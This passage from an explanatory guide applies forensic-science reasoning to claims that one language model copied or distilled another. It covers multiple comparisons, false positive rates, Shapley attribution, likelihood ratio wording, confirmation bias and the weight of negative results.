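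The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of pairs. To keep the overall risk to at most 5% with 780 pairs, each pair needs a p-value of at most 0.05/780, or about 0.00006. With 50 independent shadow models, the lowest p-value the distillation test by Chen and Du can give is about 0.02, and it would need 15,599 models to reach the threshold. Tests that compare weights directly can easily give low enough values.

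Another option is to retest the flagged pairs with new prompts and a different kind of test. If the new test has a 1% false positive rate, retesting will probably remove all 15 false positives. This works only if the two tests make independent mistakes. If both measure style, they may wrongly flag the same pairs.

The false-positive rate depends on which innocent pairs the researchers used to measure it. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a 2023 test in which firearms examiners compared four bullets with one from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun, but one was easy to rule out because it came from a completely different type of firearm. For the other three, 19.2% of answers were false matches. A test for copied models also needs hard innocent cases, such as the same-text controls described earlier. A rate measured on models with little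 in common will be too low for rival models trained on the same web crawl.

The number of comparisons also matters for text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, the Google and Writer models with nearly identical wrong answers. They stood out among the 2,485 possible pairs of 71 models. With that many pairs, a one-in-1,000 coincidence would turn up two or three times. A one-in-a-million coincidence would still be surprising, because the chance of seeing it in any pair is about 1 in 400. Vanderplas and colleagues recommend that examiners always report how many items they searched, how many matches the search returned and how many they examined further.

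### How much did each cause contribute?

Several causes can be real at once, so the useful question is how much each one contributes. The answer can depend on which other causes are present. In the invented crossed design, agreement on metaphors was 30% when models shared neither text nor post-training, 40% when they shared only text, 50% when they shared only post-training and 68% when they shared both. Sharing both therefore added 38 points.

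| Method | Text | Post-training | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each cause alone | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Remove each cause from the pair that shares both | 18 | 28 | 46 |
| Average of the two | 14 | 24 | 38 |

Adding the causes one at a time leaves 8 points unexplained, because those points appear only when both causes are present. Removing the causes one at a time counts the same 8 points twice. A cause's Shapley value is the average of its two results. These values add up correctly, but only by splitting the 8 points equally between the causes. That split is a convention, so an investigator should report the four original percentages alongside any shares.

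Causes can also substitute for each other. Suppose two encyclopedias contain the same error, and two models repeat it 70% of the time if they trained on at least one of the encyclopedias and 10% of the time if they trained on neither. Removing one encyclopedia changes nothing, which might suggest that it had no effect, but removing both lowers agreement by 60 percentage points. Developers who test a suspected source by retraining without it should therefore also remove other sources that make the same claim.

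Shares like these describe rates over many prompts or training runs. If a single habit, such as the ball of string, appears only when both text and post-training are present, it may make no sense to attribute 40% of it to text and 60% to post-training.

### Reporting strength in words and numbers

The Forensic Science Regulator provides a scale for putting likelihood ratios into words when data are limited:

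| Likelihood ratio | The findings are, under explanation 1 compared with explanation 2 |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | no more probable |
| 3–10 | slightly more probable |
| 10–100 | more probable |
| 100–1,000 | much more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | very much more probable |

Treating the style findings as independent would have raised the likelihood ratio in the packing-list case from 60 to 240, moving it up a category. A suitable report would be: "Our findings are between ten and one hundred times more probable if B trained on A's outputs than if the companies trained their models separately on web text. We have not ruled out a common third source."

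The range is better than "60" because the probabilities behind it are rough. The Regulator recommends an exact figure only when good data support every part of the calculation. If one of the three ratios is a guess, the investigator should report the whole result as a judgement. Experts who rely only on their experience should give their conclusion in words, say that others may disagree, and not let anyone convert the words into a number.

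A likelihood ratio of 60 multiplies the starting odds of copying by 60. Starting odds of 1 to 20 become 3 to 1, but starting odds of 1 to 600 become only 1 to 10, so copying would still be unlikely. Reading the ratio itself as the final odds is a mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. An investigator should therefore publish the ratio and let readers apply their own starting odds.

Reports also need to name the alternative explanation. The Regulator advises experts who have only one side's account not to call findings "consistent with" it, since the findings may fit another account equally well. Calling style evidence "consistent with distillation" has the same weakness.

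Forensic experts also separate where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether it was a crime. For models, the equivalent questions are whether A's text was in B's training data, whether B's developer collected it deliberately, and whether that broke a contract or the law. Tests of the models mostly address the first question. Access logs may show what the developer did, and a court has to decide whether it was legal.

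### Choosing the comparison after seeing the match

In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, as the source of a fingerprint found after the Madrid train bombings. He spent 14 days in custody. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, attributes the error partly to an unusual similarity between Mayfield's print and the real source's. The examiner had also changed his analysis of the Madrid print after looking at Mayfield's. FBI examiners now have to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they see any suspect's.

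Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, calls this backward reasoning, and argues that there is more opportunity for it when examiners have more choices to make. Investigators of language models have many choices, including which prompts, traits, control models and threshold to use. Someone who notices a preference for dry wit in A and then looks for dry wit in B will probably find some.

To avoid this, the investigator should list B's unusual traits by comparing B with its own earlier version, before reading anything by A. The investigator should then set the threshold and compare the list with unlabelled texts from several possible teachers and from some models that can't have taught B, which serve the same purpose as the innocent people in a police line-up. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* tested such line-ups with mock fingerprint examiners. The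 line-ups substantially reduced false matches to innocent suspects, but weren't better overall because they were less useful for clearing suspects.

### Treating "no copying found" as "independent"

An expert who looks for a substance and finds none can report that as a fact, but can't state as a fact that none was there. The value of a negative result depends on how often the test detects real cases:

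$$LR_{\text{negative}} = \frac{1-\text{detection rate}}{1-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

Stemma, the lineage test based on shared mistakes, detected 87.8% of related pairs with a false-positive rate of 1%. A negative result therefore multiplies the odds of shared weights by about 0.12, so odds of 1 to 20 would fall to about 1 to 160. The reference-based distillation procedure detected only one of seven students taught by Llama 3.3 70B. Even if it never gave false alarms, a negative result for that teacher would lower odds of 1 to 20 only to about 1 to 23.

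People can also give negative evidence too little weight. Cole and Schamp (2026), in *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases*, examined 218 US cases in which people were convicted and later exonerated. In 53 of them, experts had consistently excluded the defendant as the source of a print. An exclusion may just mean that the person left no usable print, so its strength depends on whether the real offender would have left one.

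Investigators should therefore publish the detection rate, and anything that lowers it, with every negative result. For example, *Watermark Basins* (2026), a study of distillation from a watermarked teacher, measured how its test weakens when the teacher's text is rewritten or after further fine-tuning. It also reported results for models that were not distilled from that teacher. Even a perfect test for copying could not rule out shared documents, vendors or rules as reasons for agreement.

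### Wording for five claims

These wordings go from the weakest claim to the strongest. The numbers in them are examples.

| Wording | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "These models agree: they gave the same answer to 80% of the questions, compared with 65% expected by chance." | Questions chosen in advance, repeated answers, web search off, and a suitable null baseline |
| "We found no sign of common weights or copied outputs. Our tests detect 88% and 60% of known cases." | Tests for both, with detection rates measured on similar models, and a list of routes not tested |
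| "These models agree without common weights or training on each other's outputs." | Weight tests, plus complete records showing that neither model, nor a common third model, wrote, selected or scored the training data |
| "This agreement persists between models trained on separate documents of the same kind." | Everything above, disjoint data with near-copies removed, several training runs, and base models or different post-training |
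| "This agreement persists across different kinds of source, namely English web text and Chinese newspapers." | Everything above, with sources that differ in language, period or sense, no model-written text, and checks that the questions mean the same to each model |

Outsiders studying closed assistants can report that the assistants agree and that they found no evidence of copying. To make stronger claims, they need the developers' records, or they have to limit those claims to smaller models whose training they can control. A result from small models supports a claim about commercial assistants only if the same agreement appears in both and doesn't weaken as the small models get larger.
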